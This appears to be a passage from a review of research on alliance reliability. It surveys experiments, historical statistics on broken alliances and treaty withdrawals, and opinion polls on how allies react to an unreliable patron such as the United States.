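Paying more to the cooperative partner worked best. It meant that a victim would lose little by leaving and a cheat would lose a lot, whereas in an alliance a dependent client usually loses much more than its patron when they separate. The computer that assigned the payments also had exact information about who had worked, while allies often dispute who broke the deal.

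In all these versions, behaviour decided who got the larger payment, whereas a patron has the better outside option from the start, however it behaves. Wilson and Wu noted that a permanently unequal split of this kind could allow "abusive" outcomes, but they didn't test this.

### When one side is scarce

Labour-market experiments come closer to modelling unequal partners, because they make one side harder to replace. In *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), firms offered a wage and asked for a level of effort. Workers who accepted were guaranteed the wage and then chose how much effort to make. Nobody enforced the request, but firms ended relationships with workers who made little effort, and the relationships that lasted combined high effort with generous pay.

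In the first study, each session had ten workers for seven firms, so three workers were always unemployed. *Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) reversed this, with ten firms for seven workers. Across the two studies, 493 students in Zurich took part. A firm earned ten times the worker's effort, minus the wage, and the game lasted 15 periods.

| | Ten workers, seven firms | Ten firms, seven workers |
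|---|---|---|
| Average wage | 40.1 | 54.2 |
| Average effort, from 1 to 10 | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| Firm's average profit per trade | 28.9 | 12.8 |
| Trades within relationships of six or more periods | 45% | 23% |
| Renewal offers that workers accepted | 98% | 72% |

Only workers could break their word in this game. When workers were scarce, one who shirked could easily find another firm, which put workers in a position like that of a patron with several would-be clients. Yet they worked almost as hard as workers who faced unemployment. They used their position to get 35 percent higher wages, and they often changed firms when they received a better offer or their own firm failed to raise their pay.

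Shirking may have been rare partly because people tend to repay generosity. When workers were scarce but firms couldn't recognise them from one period to the next, average effort was still 4.9 on a scale that started at 1, so high wages drew some effort without any threat. At wages above 40, scarce workers made less effort for the same pay than workers who feared unemployment, so having alternatives made them somewhat less reliable. Their effort also dropped earlier and further as the last period approached.

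These results suggest that a party with good alternatives may not need to break its promises, because it can charge more for keeping them. They don't test hold-up, since each contract lasted one period and firms invested nothing.

### Stubborn demands

Wages in these markets came from competing offers, but when two partners bargain alone, one may try to get better terms by seeming unable to compromise. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's theory of this tactic by asking pairs of people to divide a sum of money. Each person demanded a share, and if the demands added up to more than the sum, each could hold out or give in, and waiting was costly. The experimenters mixed in computer players that never gave in. People copied these players' demands, but they also made aggressive demands too often and held out longer than they should have.

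Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, let players quit the bargaining. Players took turns proposing how to split a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round, and some faced computer players that always demanded 70 percent. Quitting gave each side a third of the sum, slightly more than the 30 percent the computer players offered. In theory, nobody should copy the 70 percent demand, because a sensible opponent would quit.

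When everyone knew about the stubborn computer players, the option to quit sharply reduced both how often people imitated them and how long disputes lasted. Without computer players, it did not reduce aggressive demands, though disputes still ended sooner. People quit too often, and some gave up money to avoid an unequal deal, so the two sides were no better off overall than when nobody could quit.

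An outside option worth a third of the total protects a client only against demands for more than two thirds. A client with a worthless outside option has no such protection, though it might still refuse out of anger, as some of these players did.

### Extortion

A patron can also keep just enough of its promises to make cooperation worthwhile for its client. Game theorists call this an extortion strategy. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the extortioner rewards cooperation often enough that the other player earns more by cooperating than by cheating. But whenever the other player's earnings rise, the extortioner's rise by more.

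Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested such strategies in 2014 by pairing people with computer programs, some extortionate and some generous. Every extortioner earned more than its human opponent. But the generous programs earned more on average than the extortionate ones, because people refused to cooperate fully with an extortioner, even though refusing cost them money, and the extortioner lost even more as a result.

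*Extortion Can Outperform Generosity in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2016) reports the opposite result from a longer game in which people knew they were playing a computer. In time they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and the extortionate programs earned more. People may resist extortion because they hope to teach the other side a lesson or because they resent unfair treatment by a person, and neither motive makes much sense against a program. If so, clients would give in most readily to a patron they believe will never change.

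In both experiments, the extortioner had no power over its partner beyond its choice of strategy. Hilbe, Kristin Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave one randomly chosen member of each group the right to replace another member after every ten rounds. Cooperation generally rose. Almost half of the people with this power became extortioners, cooperating less than the others, who kept cooperating. They earned substantially more than people who had the same power but didn't extort.

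This experiment is the closest laboratory counterpart to a patron with many clients. The other members could not similarly replace the person exploiting them, and they had no time to develop an alternative.

### Stakes, strangers and short horizons

Wilson and Wu's participants earned between $5 and $77.75, and those in the Zurich labour markets earned about 60 Swiss francs, then worth roughly $40, for two hours. A participant who refuses an unfair deal gives up only a few dollars, whereas a small state that leaves its protector might be invaded. Experiments therefore probably overstate how readily a very dependent client would leave.

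Short games are probably biased in the other direction. Wilson and Wu's partnerships lasted five rounds on average, and their exit payments never changed, so a victim could not improve its alternatives and make the breach costly later. The players also began as strangers, while allies have often dealt with each other for decades. A long record of kept promises might make a client more forgiving, or make a breach more shocking. Each participant decided alone, without voters, generals or a cabinet.

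Cooperation can fade even when much more is at stake. William & Mary's *New study shows how and why cooperation declines over time* describes five years of group lending in Sierra Leone, with more than 7,000 borrowers and 47,000 repayments. If a group failed to repay its loan in full, every member lost access to future credit. But these borrowers were equals who depended on one another, unlike a client and its patron.

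Cleaner fish on coral reefs eat parasites off larger fish, their "clients", but prefer to bite off the clients' protective mucus, which harms them. Some clients depend on a single cleaning station near where they live and others roam past several, which allows a natural comparison. The biologist Redouan Bshary and colleagues found that cleaners tend to serve roaming clients first when both kinds are waiting. A roaming client that a cleaner ignores or bites tends to go elsewhere next time. A client with only one station can't do that, so it chases the cleaner, which then treats it better on its next visit. The client risks little by chasing a small fish, but a small state that confronts its patron may risk much more.

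## Statistical studies: what happens to states that break alliances or leave treaties

Political scientists have compiled records of alliances and treaties covering two centuries to study stakes that no experiment can reproduce. They compare what happened to states that broke their commitments with what happened to those that kept them. The comparison is harder to interpret than a laboratory result because the states were not randomly assigned to break or keep a deal.

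### How often allies keep their word in war

The first statistical studies, in the 1980s, found that states joined their allies' wars in only 27 or 23 percent of cases. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for Norway's defence research institute, describes how later researchers revised these figures. Some alliances promise only consultation or neutrality, so a state that stays out of an ally's war may still be keeping its promise. Brett Ashley Leeds and colleagues therefore compared each state's conduct with the terms of its treaty. In 2000 they reported that states honoured 74.5 percent of the alliances tested by war between 1816 and 1945.

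Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) took the same approach but continued the count to 2003, and the share of commitments honoured fell to 50 percent. For defence pacts, in which allies promise to help each other if attacked, it was 41 percent. In their data, the United States has not honoured a single alliance commitment since 1945, even though most of its alliances have survived.

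Storm thinks this result reflects the method more than American conduct. A commitment counts as honoured in the data only if the state goes to war beside its ally. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, the United States sent warships and supplies to help Taiwan but did not join the fighting, and this measure leaves out such help.

Treaty wording also makes broken promises hard to identify. The United States had limited its promise under the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization (SEATO) to cases of communist aggression, so India's war with Pakistan in 1971 did not trigger it. But a separate 1959 agreement also committed the United States to Pakistan's defence. A researcher who looked only at the SEATO treaty might therefore miss a broken promise.

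*What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, a newer recount covering two hundred years, finds that allies kept their commitments about two thirds of the time overall. It also finds that they were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but a few closely related cases account for that drop.

| Count | Period | What the researchers counted | Commitments honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
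| Early studies | From the early 19th century to 1965 | States joining their allies' wars | 27% and 23% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Conduct that matched the treaty's terms | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | The same, extended | 50% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | Two centuries | Alliances invoked by war, with revised rules | About two thirds |

All of these percentages leave out alliances that no enemy attacked, so they don't measure how likely a typical ally is to come to the rescue. If enemies avoid attacking a state whose allies they expect to fight, the alliances that wars test are disproportionately the doubtful ones. Storm therefore suspects that alliances are more reliable than the percentages imply.

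States also break alliances in peacetime. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck, 2019) uses a list of violators that includes states that ended an alliance unilaterally or broke off diplomatic relations with their ally. By this broader definition, 71 of 272 two-member alliances between 1919 and 1989 (26 percent) ended in a violation.

### Finding new allies after a breach

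If breaking an alliance damages a state's reputation for keeping promises, that state should find it harder to form new alliances. Douglas Gibler tested this in 2008 and found that states that had honoured their past commitments were more likely to form new alliances than states that had not. He treated reputation as belonging to the leader, so a new government started with a clean record.

Mark Crescenzi and colleagues (2012) treated reputation as belonging to the state and let it fade over time. In their account, a government judges a possible ally by how that ally has treated states like the government's own. A sensible client in the reputation models would do the same, because a patron's treatment of a small neighbour with similar policies is better evidence of what to expect than its treatment of a great power.

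LeVeck and Narang (2017) concluded that breaking an alliance affects later alliances only if it helps other states tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. If nearly every state is breaking its commitments, as might happen in a general crisis, others learn little about a state from its breach.

These studies show that breaking an alliance hurts a state on average. But unreliable states continue to find allies, so the harm falls well short of the exclusion they would face in the simplest models. These states may still lose if their new partners demand better terms or guarantees.

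### When partners can demand safeguards

Allies can protect themselves with a tighter treaty that specifies more precisely when the obligations apply, links the alliance to trade or other benefits that a violator would lose, or sets up joint military bodies. These terms limit the members' freedom, so a state will accept them only if it needs the alliance enough.

Mattes (2012), in *Reputation, Symmetry, and Alliance Design*, examined two-member alliances formed between 1919 and 2001. When the members had similar power and one had a record of violations, the treaty tended to include stronger safeguards. When one member was much stronger, a bad record generally had no such effect. The weaker member had more reason to worry but too little bargaining power to insist on safeguards, and the stronger one could manage without them.

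This is the clearest statistical sign that dependence protects a patron from the consequences of breaking its word. A client with an outside option of 0 can't turn down a treaty just because it is vague. Weak states may get reassurance in other ways, however. Foreign troops stationed on a client's border can be worth more than a precise clause, and a study of treaty texts would miss them. *Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's dissertation on alliance design, similarly found that states use both precise wording and joint institutions to address doubts about a partner's reliability.

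Narang and LeVeck looked at another kind of protection. They compared alliances to investments and asked whether states spread their risk, as an investor who holds shaky bonds also buys safer ones. They scored each state by the number of alliances it had broken and found three patterns:

- Each past violation made a state about 4 percent more likely to enter an alliance with several members, as opposed to one with a single partner. If one of several allies fails to turn up, the others may still come.
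- Within an alliance, members with worse records tended to have greater military power.
- If a state's least reliable partner had one more violation on its record, the state had about 5 percent more two-member alliances.

The second pattern could arise because partners tolerate a poor record from powerful states, whose help is worth having even when it is uncertain. It could also arise without such tolerance, because powerful states join more alliances and so have more to break. Narang and LeVeck acknowledge a similar difficulty with the third pattern, since a state with many allies is more likely to have at least one unreliable ally, whether or not it signed the other treaties as insurance.

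If the insurance interpretation is right, a patron that breaks its commitments keeps its clients but loses leverage over them, because each new treaty they sign improves their outside options. A count of the patron's alliances would not show this loss. Each violation has a small effect, and the client still has an unreliable patron in the meantime.

### What an unreliable ally costs its partner

An ally's reliability also affects how enemies behave. Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, argued that a challenger is more willing to make demands when it expects the ally to stay out, while the state it threatens is more willing to give way because it expects to fight alone. Unreliable alliances should therefore attract more disputes, but those disputes should be less likely to escalate.

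They tested this on disputes from 1816 to 2000. They used recent changes in an ally's military strength in place of governments' private doubts, which are not on record. A state that has become much stronger or weaker since it signed a treaty may value the treaty less, and Leeds found in 2003 that such changes are among the strongest predictors of broken alliances in wartime. Both predictions held, but the measure is imperfect because a change in an ally's strength also changes how useful its help would be.

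A client may therefore make concessions to its neighbours because its patron is unreliable, without a war or any visible betrayal. The patron may suffer little from this, or may even welcome a client that avoids trouble and is less likely to draw it into a war. These concessions also complicate the counts of alliances honoured in war. The counts omit reliable alliances that deterred an attack, but also unreliable ones whose members gave in before the fighting started, so the net effect on the percentages is hard to guess.

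### Leaving as a bargaining move

Most treaties allow members to leave after giving notice, so withdrawal usually breaks no rule. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2005 that leaving openly can signal respect for agreements, because the state could have stayed and cheated. A state can also use withdrawal to bargain, by offering to return on better terms.

von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found 488 exits from international organisations since 1914. Of these, 387 were withdrawals, or three to four a year, and the rest were suspensions that other members imposed. Withdrawals have not become more common, despite the impression left by recent headlines. The states that leave tend to want different policies from the other members, and they are often losing power relative to them. A declining state has reason to force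 the issue early, because its bargaining position will be worse later.

By one estimate, states carry out only about one withdrawal threat in ten. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the rates that postal services charge each other for foreign mail. The United States obtained lower costs, particularly with China, and cancelled its withdrawal before the notice period ended. That year he also threatened to leave NATO, and the allies sped up their planned increases in military spending.

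The one-in-ten figure depends on what counts as a threat. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats to leave regional organisations since 1945 and more than 50 actual exits. This suggests that states carry out more than one in ten threats, although some may have left without threatening to first. Panke and colleagues also found that the organisations often became stronger in response to threats and exits, which the states that wanted to leave may not have intended.

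### What the leavers got

A powerful member's departure should give the others the strongest reason to offer concessions. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, listed 108 withdrawals by economically powerful members and found that the state later returned in 53 of them. They sorted the cases by whether the organisation reformed:

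| | The state returned | The state stayed away |
|---|---|---|
| **The organisation reformed** | United States and UNESCO, 1983–2003 | United States and the UN Industrial Development Organization, from 1995 |
| **It did not reform** | South Africa and the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, 1963–1993 | United States and the International Rubber Study Group, from 2011 |

The UNESCO case looks most like successful bargaining. The United States left the UN's cultural and scientific agency over complaints about its spending, and when President George W. Bush announced the US return, he said the agency had reformed. But Bush also wanted international support for the "war on terror" and the coming war in Iraq, so reform was only part of the reason for returning.

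The United States left UNESCO again in 2018 and returned in 2023, partly to stop China from gaining influence in its absence. In 2025 it announced a third departure, effective at the end of December 2026. UNESCO has accepted it back twice, much like a client that forgives a breach without compensation. An organisation that has lost a large contributor has little reason to delay its return.

The Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left. It cut staff and restructured, and these reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, but the United States did not return. Britain then left in 2012, and eight more states followed over the next five years. South Africa left the food agency when other African states were campaigning against apartheid. It returned after apartheid ended, so its return followed a change in South Africa rather than in the agency.

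Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also studied whether these departures cause organisations to collapse, using data on 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They found no clear difference in the risk of collapse after an ordinary member withdrew, but a much lower risk in the year after a powerful member did. They suggest that a powerful member's departure may prompt reforms or unite the remaining members.

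The absence of collapses after powerful states left is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 0.7 percent of organisations in the data collapse in any one year, so chance alone would produce less than one collapse after about a hundred such departures. Withdrawal by a founding member was associated with roughly five times the normal risk of collapse, but with so few collapses, this estimate probably depends on a handful of organisations. The United States is both a founder and the most powerful member of NATO, so the two findings would point in opposite directions if it withdrew.

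What a state can get elsewhere matters more to its decision to leave an organisation than whether the organisation survives. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter of their book on exits from international organisations, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) found that after countries withdrew, market analysts rated them as riskier and investors had less confidence in them. Other states were also less likely to sign later treaties with them or elect them to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council. However, states that left economic organisations suffered only limited material losses on average.

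Some of these consequences don't apply to the strongest states. The five permanent members of the Security Council, for example, never need to win an election for their seats. A state can also replace some of the benefits it gives up. Clint Peinhardt and Rachel Wellhausen found in 2016 that states leaving investment treaties kept most of their legal protections, because other treaties covered the same ground. But Zorzeta Bakaki and Tobias Böhmelt found in 2023 that a state leaving an economic organisation was less likely to make a two-country trade agreement in the following year.

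### Who holds a departure against the leaver

The reputation models predict that every potential partner will notice a breach and become more cautious. Alternatively, only the treaty's remaining members may react. Schmidt (2023) tested these predictions in *Damaged Relations* with records of 2,579 treaties among three or more states from 1945 to 2010.

Schmidt identified 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty while the others stayed. For each case, he counted how many of the leaver's other treaties each remaining member joined per year. He compared these members with states outside the treaty that had similar power, trade and earlier cooperation with the leaver. If leaving had no effect, the two groups' rates of joining should have stayed parallel after the exit.

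Over the seven years after an exit, remaining members joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with the leaver relative to the outsiders, whose behaviour did not change. An average treaty had about 25 members, which together would normally have joined 368 treaties with the leaver in that time, counting each ratification separately. After an exit they joined about 339, so each member joined roughly one fewer treaty out of about fifteen.

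The loss was larger when a great power left, when the treaty had many members, and when the treaty set up an international organisation. Leaving an economic or security treaty also reduced cooperation on human rights and the environment, while leaving a human rights or environmental treaty had a weaker effect on economic and security cooperation. A change of leader in the state that left made little difference, which counts against Gibler's assumption that reputations belong to leaders.

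This is good evidence that leaving harms the state that leaves, and that the harm comes mainly from the partners left behind. It is weaker evidence that outsiders learn nothing. A state that joins a treaty with thirty other members depends very little on any one of them, so an outsider might lose faith in the leaver and still sign a treaty that includes it. An outsider deciding whether to disband its army in return for the leaver's protection would have much more reason to care. Market analysts' worse ratings of states that left organisations also suggest that some outsiders take notice.

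The treaty count has other limits. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties. The UN's records also omit states that stopped complying without formally leaving, which are probably the more damaging breaches. Every ratification counts equally, whether the treaty governs nuclear weapons or postal rates. In one of Schmidt's alternative tests, the effect was indistinguishable from zero for exits before 1980.

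A later paper by Schmidt finds that withdrawal pushes the remaining members to reform the treaty that the state left, but damages relations and slows reform in other treaties. A state that leaves to force change may succeed on that issue but do worse on others, and the remaining members may choose reforms that suit themselves.

### France leaves NATO's command, 1966

Schmidt examined one security case in detail. Charles de Gaulle said in 1958 that he would leave NATO if he governed France. As president, he pulled the French Mediterranean fleet out of NATO's command in 1959 and later barred the alliance's nuclear weapons from French soil. In March 1966 he announced that France would leave the agreement that governed allied forces on each other's territory, and told the allied forces in France to leave. NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. The American defence secretary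 estimated the cost of leaving France at $175 million to $275 million.

The allies were furious, although they had been preparing for the announcement since the previous summer. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, asked de Gaulle whether the order included the dead Americans in military cemeteries. President Johnson had told officials to stay polite and avoid reprisals, but senior American and West German officials still sought tougher terms for the French troops in West Germany. Britain coordinated a common response with the other allies.

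NATO members then joined fewer treaties with France relative to other states. The gap lasted until about the time of de Gaulle's death in 1970 and had closed by 1972. Allies could treat the breach as the act of one unusual president and wait for the next, but Schmidt's wider data do not show this pattern. States outside NATO showed little sign of alarm, and the Soviet ambassador said his country would be happy to sign an alliance or a non-aggression treaty with France.

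Schmidt argues that France's isolation also helped its partners make progress without it. The United States pushed through a round of trade talks, and other states concluded the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which France did not join until 1992. Britain took the opportunity to revive its bid to join the European Economic Community. But France could still block its partners despite its isolation, and de Gaulle vetoed Britain's bid in 1967.

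On balance, the move probably benefited France, at least by de Gaulle's own standards. France gained control over its forces and territory while remaining a party to the alliance treaty. Its location also protected it, because the allies could not easily defend West Germany while leaving France exposed, and any Soviet land attack would have reached West Germany first. France was closer to a client than a patron here, and it benefited from its protector's indirect stake in the whole region. A small state without that position could not count on the same treatment.

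### Whether governments judge each other by the past

Some political scientists doubt that reputations matter much. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer argued that governments attribute behaviour they dislike to a state's character and behaviour they like to its circumstances. If an ally stands firm, its partners conclude that it had to, so they don't become more confident that it will stand firm in future. If it backs down, they may decide that it is weak. On this view, a patron can lose a good reputation with its clients but can hardly earn one, so fighting a war to impress them is a mistake.

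In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press concluded that leaders in the crises before the Second World War and in the Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba judged their opponents mainly by present power and interests. Soviet leaders repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, but Western officials did not take the next threat less seriously. A client that reasons this way would ask whether its patron has the forces and the motive to defend it now, and would care little about an ally the patron dropped ten years ago.

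Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo replied to Press in 2015 with a statistical study of military disputes. They found that states that had backed down in one dispute were substantially more likely to be challenged later. Press's evidence comes from crises, which may be a poor test of whether reputation matters. If a state's reputation deters most challengers, the crises that do occur involve opponents who have already taken that reputation into account and have other reasons to persist.

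Both sides were arguing mostly about resolve, meaning willingness to fight an enemy, but a patron's clients also care whether it will treat them fairly. Schmidt's results don't fully support either side. Outsiders mostly ignored the exits, as Press would expect, but the partners left behind remembered them for years, even after the leaver's government changed. Material interests mattered too, because more harmful exits had wider effects. For a patron thinking of dropping one client, the danger seems greatest among the other members of the same arrangement.

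### States choose which deals to break

All these estimates come from breaches that some government thought worth committing, so they can understate how much the average patron would lose by breaking a deal. Suppose a breach gains a patron 3 units once. Half of all patrons have clients that would leave for good, a total loss of 9 units, and the other half have clients that would stay, causing no loss. If every patron knows which kind of client it has, only the second half break their deals, and a researcher who studies those breaches finds no loss. If all the patrons had broken their deals, the average loss would have been 4.5 units, more than the gain.

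So a patron whose clients have good alternatives can't take reassurance from the small average loss in the record. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas expected limited material losses partly because states tend to leave when they can bear the consequences. Nieman and Gibler make a related point in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, a summary of their research. They argue that whether a state keeps its commitments depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, not on whether it is a democracy.

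Selection can also make breaking a deal look more damaging than it is. States often leave when relations have already gone bad and cooperation would have fallen anyway. Schmidt tested for this by assigning each exit a date earlier than the real one. With few exceptions, cooperation had not dropped before the real announcement, which makes it more likely that the exits caused the later decline. The test doesn't show how leaving would have affected states that considered it but stayed.

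Comparing the partners of states that left with similar states outside the agreement has the same limit. It can estimate how much leaving hurt the states that left, but a government that stayed may have done so because it expected leaving to hurt it much more. The problem is worse when one partner depends on the other, because the patron may know more than researchers do about its client's alternatives.

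The record also leaves out threats that worked. The United States won concessions by threatening to leave the Universal Postal Union, but it stayed, so the case is not among the 387 withdrawals. If partners usually make concessions when they believe a threat, many of the states that leave are those whose threats failed, and their experience is a poor guide to what a threat can gain.

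## Surveys: how the public in allied countries reacts to an unreliable patron

Survey experiments avoid the selection problem in the historical record because researchers choose at random who reads that a patron is unreliable. Any systematic difference between the groups' answers therefore comes from what they read. The weakness of these experiments is that respondents don't have to bear the consequences of their answers. They can, for example, say that the country should spend more on defence without paying a higher tax.

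### Trump's threat and Harris's promise

On 28 and 29 October 2024, a week before the American presidential election, researchers surveyed 2,973 adults in Britain (992), Sweden (1,005) and Germany (976). The polls were so close that the researchers could plausibly tell respondents that either candidate would win.

All respondents first read a short description of NATO and its target of spending 2 percent of GDP on defence. A control group read nothing more. A second group saw an electoral map on which Donald Trump won, along with his statement that he would not protect a NATO country that missed the target and would encourage Russia to "do whatever the hell they want". A third group saw the same map except that Pennsylvania went to Kamala Harris, giving her the election, along with her promise that her commitment to NATO was "ironclad". Respondents then rated their support for higher defence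 spending and for three forms of defence cooperation on five-point scales, which the researchers rescaled to 0 to 100 percent.

The table shows how far the group that read Trump's threat differed from the group that read Harris's promise, in percentage points:

| Support for | Britain | Sweden | Germany | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher defence spending | No clear difference | No clear difference | +5.7 | +2.9 |
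| Continued cooperation in NATO | −4.5 | No clear difference | No clear difference | −2.1 |
| Closer cooperation with the EU | −3.6 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These effects are small. Neighbouring answers on the scale are 25 points apart, so a rise of 2.9 points equals about one person in nine moving up by one answer. The overall fall in support for NATO is statistically significant at the usual level only after adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics.

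The third form of cooperation was national autonomy, in which a country makes its defence decisions without consulting others. Support for it was 3.9 points higher among people who read the threat than in the control group, though the increase was clear only in Britain. Readers of the threat were also 2.3 points less confident that NATO allies would help them against a Russian attack. Even so, autonomy remained the least popular choice in all three countries.

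The researchers concluded that threats raise support for spending but also encourage allies to distance themselves. The results by country make it less certain that the two effects occur together. Germany was the only country where the threat clearly raised support for spending more than the promise did, and German views of NATO did not change. In Britain the threat reduced support for NATO, but the threat and the promise raised support for spending about equally. The survey text also linked the threat to Trump, so some people may have been reacting to him.

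### Threats with and without conditions

In an earlier experiment in Poland and Germany, American threats of abandonment raised support for military spending. Promises of protection did not reduce it, which is some evidence against the common worry that reassured allies spend less on their own defense. Criticism of allies that spent too little did not raise support. *Transatlantic Shakedown*, which compared presidents' statements with NATO budgets, likewise found that public shaming was at best ineffective.

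Another experiment surveyed foreign policy elites from sixteen European NATO members about acquiring nuclear weapons, which would greatly improve a client's outside option. A threat to abandon allies unless they spent more raised support for nuclear weapons modestly, while unconditional signs of declining commitment, such as a withdrawal of American troops, raised it more. This fits the earlier calculation that clients spend more only if doing so improves their chance of protection. Spending more can improve that chance when the threat is conditional, but a patron that is leaving anyway gives clients a reason to find a substitute.

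In an August 2025 survey, 68 percent of South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons if North Korea's programme continued, according to KEI's *Public Opinion and the Future of US-Korea-Japan Trilateral Cooperation*. The question was about the North Korean threat, so the result doesn't show how much of that support comes from doubts about the United States.

### Whether precise promises help

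A client could also respond to an unreliable patron by asking for a clearer treaty. The American treaty with the Philippines, for example, covers attacks on public vessels and aircraft in the Pacific, while the treaties with Japan and South Korea lack that detail. In late 2024, Leppo used students at the University of Georgia to test whether such wording matters to people in the patron state.

The students read about a small country that the United States had promised to defend. Leppo varied whether its enemy was arming rapidly and whether the treaty specified when and where America must help. Students then rated their agreement with two statements from 0 to 100:

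| Scenario | Failing to help would harm America's reputation | America must fulfil the obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat, vague treaty | 56 | 57 |
| Low threat, precise treaty | 69 | 71 |
| High threat, vague treaty | 64 | 62 |
| High threat, precise treaty | 71 | 69 |

Precise wording mattered more than the danger the ally was in. These scores come from the 473 students left after Leppo removed inattentive or erratic answers from 1,099 completed surveys. The full sample gave similar results.

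Some students then read that the ally had repeatedly asked the United States to reduce its military presence and wanted more say over its own security. They were 5 points less likely to agree that the United States would feel compelled to honour its commitment than students who read that the ally was content with the arrangement. A client that prepares to do without its patron may therefore weaken the protection it still has, which is a serious risk for a country that needs ten years to rebuild its forces.

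In a second experiment, Leppo asked South Koreans about the opposite problem. Some read about an allied leader who was divisive and sceptical of alliances that brought the stronger partner no measurable benefit. Among the 642 respondents Leppo kept, those who read this description trusted the alliance less and felt less secure in it. They also showed more support for renegotiating the alliance, reducing military integration, and limiting the ally's right to station troops. But they did not think a more precise treaty would make them safer. They may have reasoned that a leader who ignores vague promises will ignore precise ones too, although Leppo did not test this.

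### After the fall of Kabul

The American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021 let researchers study how people react when a patron abandons somebody else. In early 2022, D. G. Kim, Joshua Byun and Jiyoung Ko surveyed people in the United States, South Korea and China, and reminded some of them of the withdrawal. Good Authority's *Did withdrawal from Afghanistan harm U.S. credibility* reports that the reminder led Americans to expect slightly less confidence in American support among foreigners, including South Koreans. The reminder made no discernible difference in South Korea or China.

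Some respondents also read that leaving Afghanistan might let the United States move military resources to East Asia. This made South Korean and Chinese respondents more confident in American commitments, but the increase was not statistically significant when South Koreans considered a war involving their own country within the next ten years.

The results support Iain Henry's argument that clients judge a patron mainly by its reliability towards them. But Afghanistan had no defence treaty with the United States and is far from Korea, so abandoning Japan, for example, might alarm South Koreans much more.

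Myrick and Marble (2026), in *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers*, found clearer damage to the patron's image. They used Gallup interviews with 17,258 people in 24 countries during the month before and the month after Kabul fell, and estimated that approval of American leadership dropped by 4.7 percentage points, over a third of the 12-point rise when Joe Biden replaced Trump. Approval of Russia and China did not rise.

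The two studies are compatible, since people can think that a government handled a withdrawal badly and still expect it to defend them. The Gallup data also provide little evidence about the clients with most at stake, because only three of the 24 countries (Lithuania, North Macedonia and Turkey) belong to NATO, and neither South Korea nor Japan is included.

### How far trust has fallen

Between February and May 2026 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, interviewed 42,151 people in 36 countries. Wike, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, report the percentage who called the United States a reliable partner to their country. The table gives some of their results:

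| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| Netherlands | 80 | 88 | 41 |
| Britain | 72 | 82 | 49 |
| Poland | – | 85 | 57 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| Hungary | – | 59 | 65 |
| Israel | – | 83 | 87 |

Trust fell less in Poland, South Korea and Japan, which rely heavily on American protection against armed neighbours, than in most of western Europe. People with no good alternative may be slower to conclude that their protector will fail them, though Sweden, where people also worry about Russia, doesn't fit this explanation.

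The fall reflects more than doubts about defence. Most of the interviews took place after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February. Across the ten European countries surveyed, a median of 85 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of Greenland, and the same percentage disapproved of his tariffs.

The starting year also affects how large the decline looks. South Korean trust in 2026 was 26 points below its 2022 level but almost the same as in 2021. *How South Koreans view their relationship with the U.S.* (Gubbala and DeSilver 2026) shows similar swings in favourable opinion of the United States, which rose from 59 percent in 2020 to 89 percent in 2022 and then fell to 45 percent in 2026. Publics seem to forgive a patron quickly when its leader changes, whereas Schmidt found that treaty partners did not. A patron with regular elections may therefore regain popularity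 long before it regains lost cooperation.

### Paying the patron or preparing to leave

People in allied countries may support higher defence spending to satisfy the patron or to prepare to manage without it. At first the two look the same, because a new brigade both meets the patron's demand and makes the client better able to manage alone. The difference appears in later bargaining, where a client with a better alternative to the alliance wins better terms.

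Weapons bought from the patron keep the client dependent on it, so where the public wants to buy weapons is a useful clue. In May 2026 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, polled people across Europe for Kobzová and Zerka's *Home Alone* (2026). The Kyiv Post reported that more than 60 percent of respondents in most countries favoured buying European weapons, and that 75 percent did in Denmark. Poland was the only country where a majority wanted to buy more from the United States, according to Newswav's *Only 11% of Europeans view the US as an ally, survey finds*.

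These answers point towards independence, but only 29 percent favoured replacing NATO with a defence organisation limited to the EU. In every country except Bulgaria, a majority expected relations with the United States to improve once Trump left office. Europeans seem to want protection against an unreliable patron while hoping they won't need it. If so, a patron that became reliable again might keep most of its alliance but sell fewer weapons to its members.

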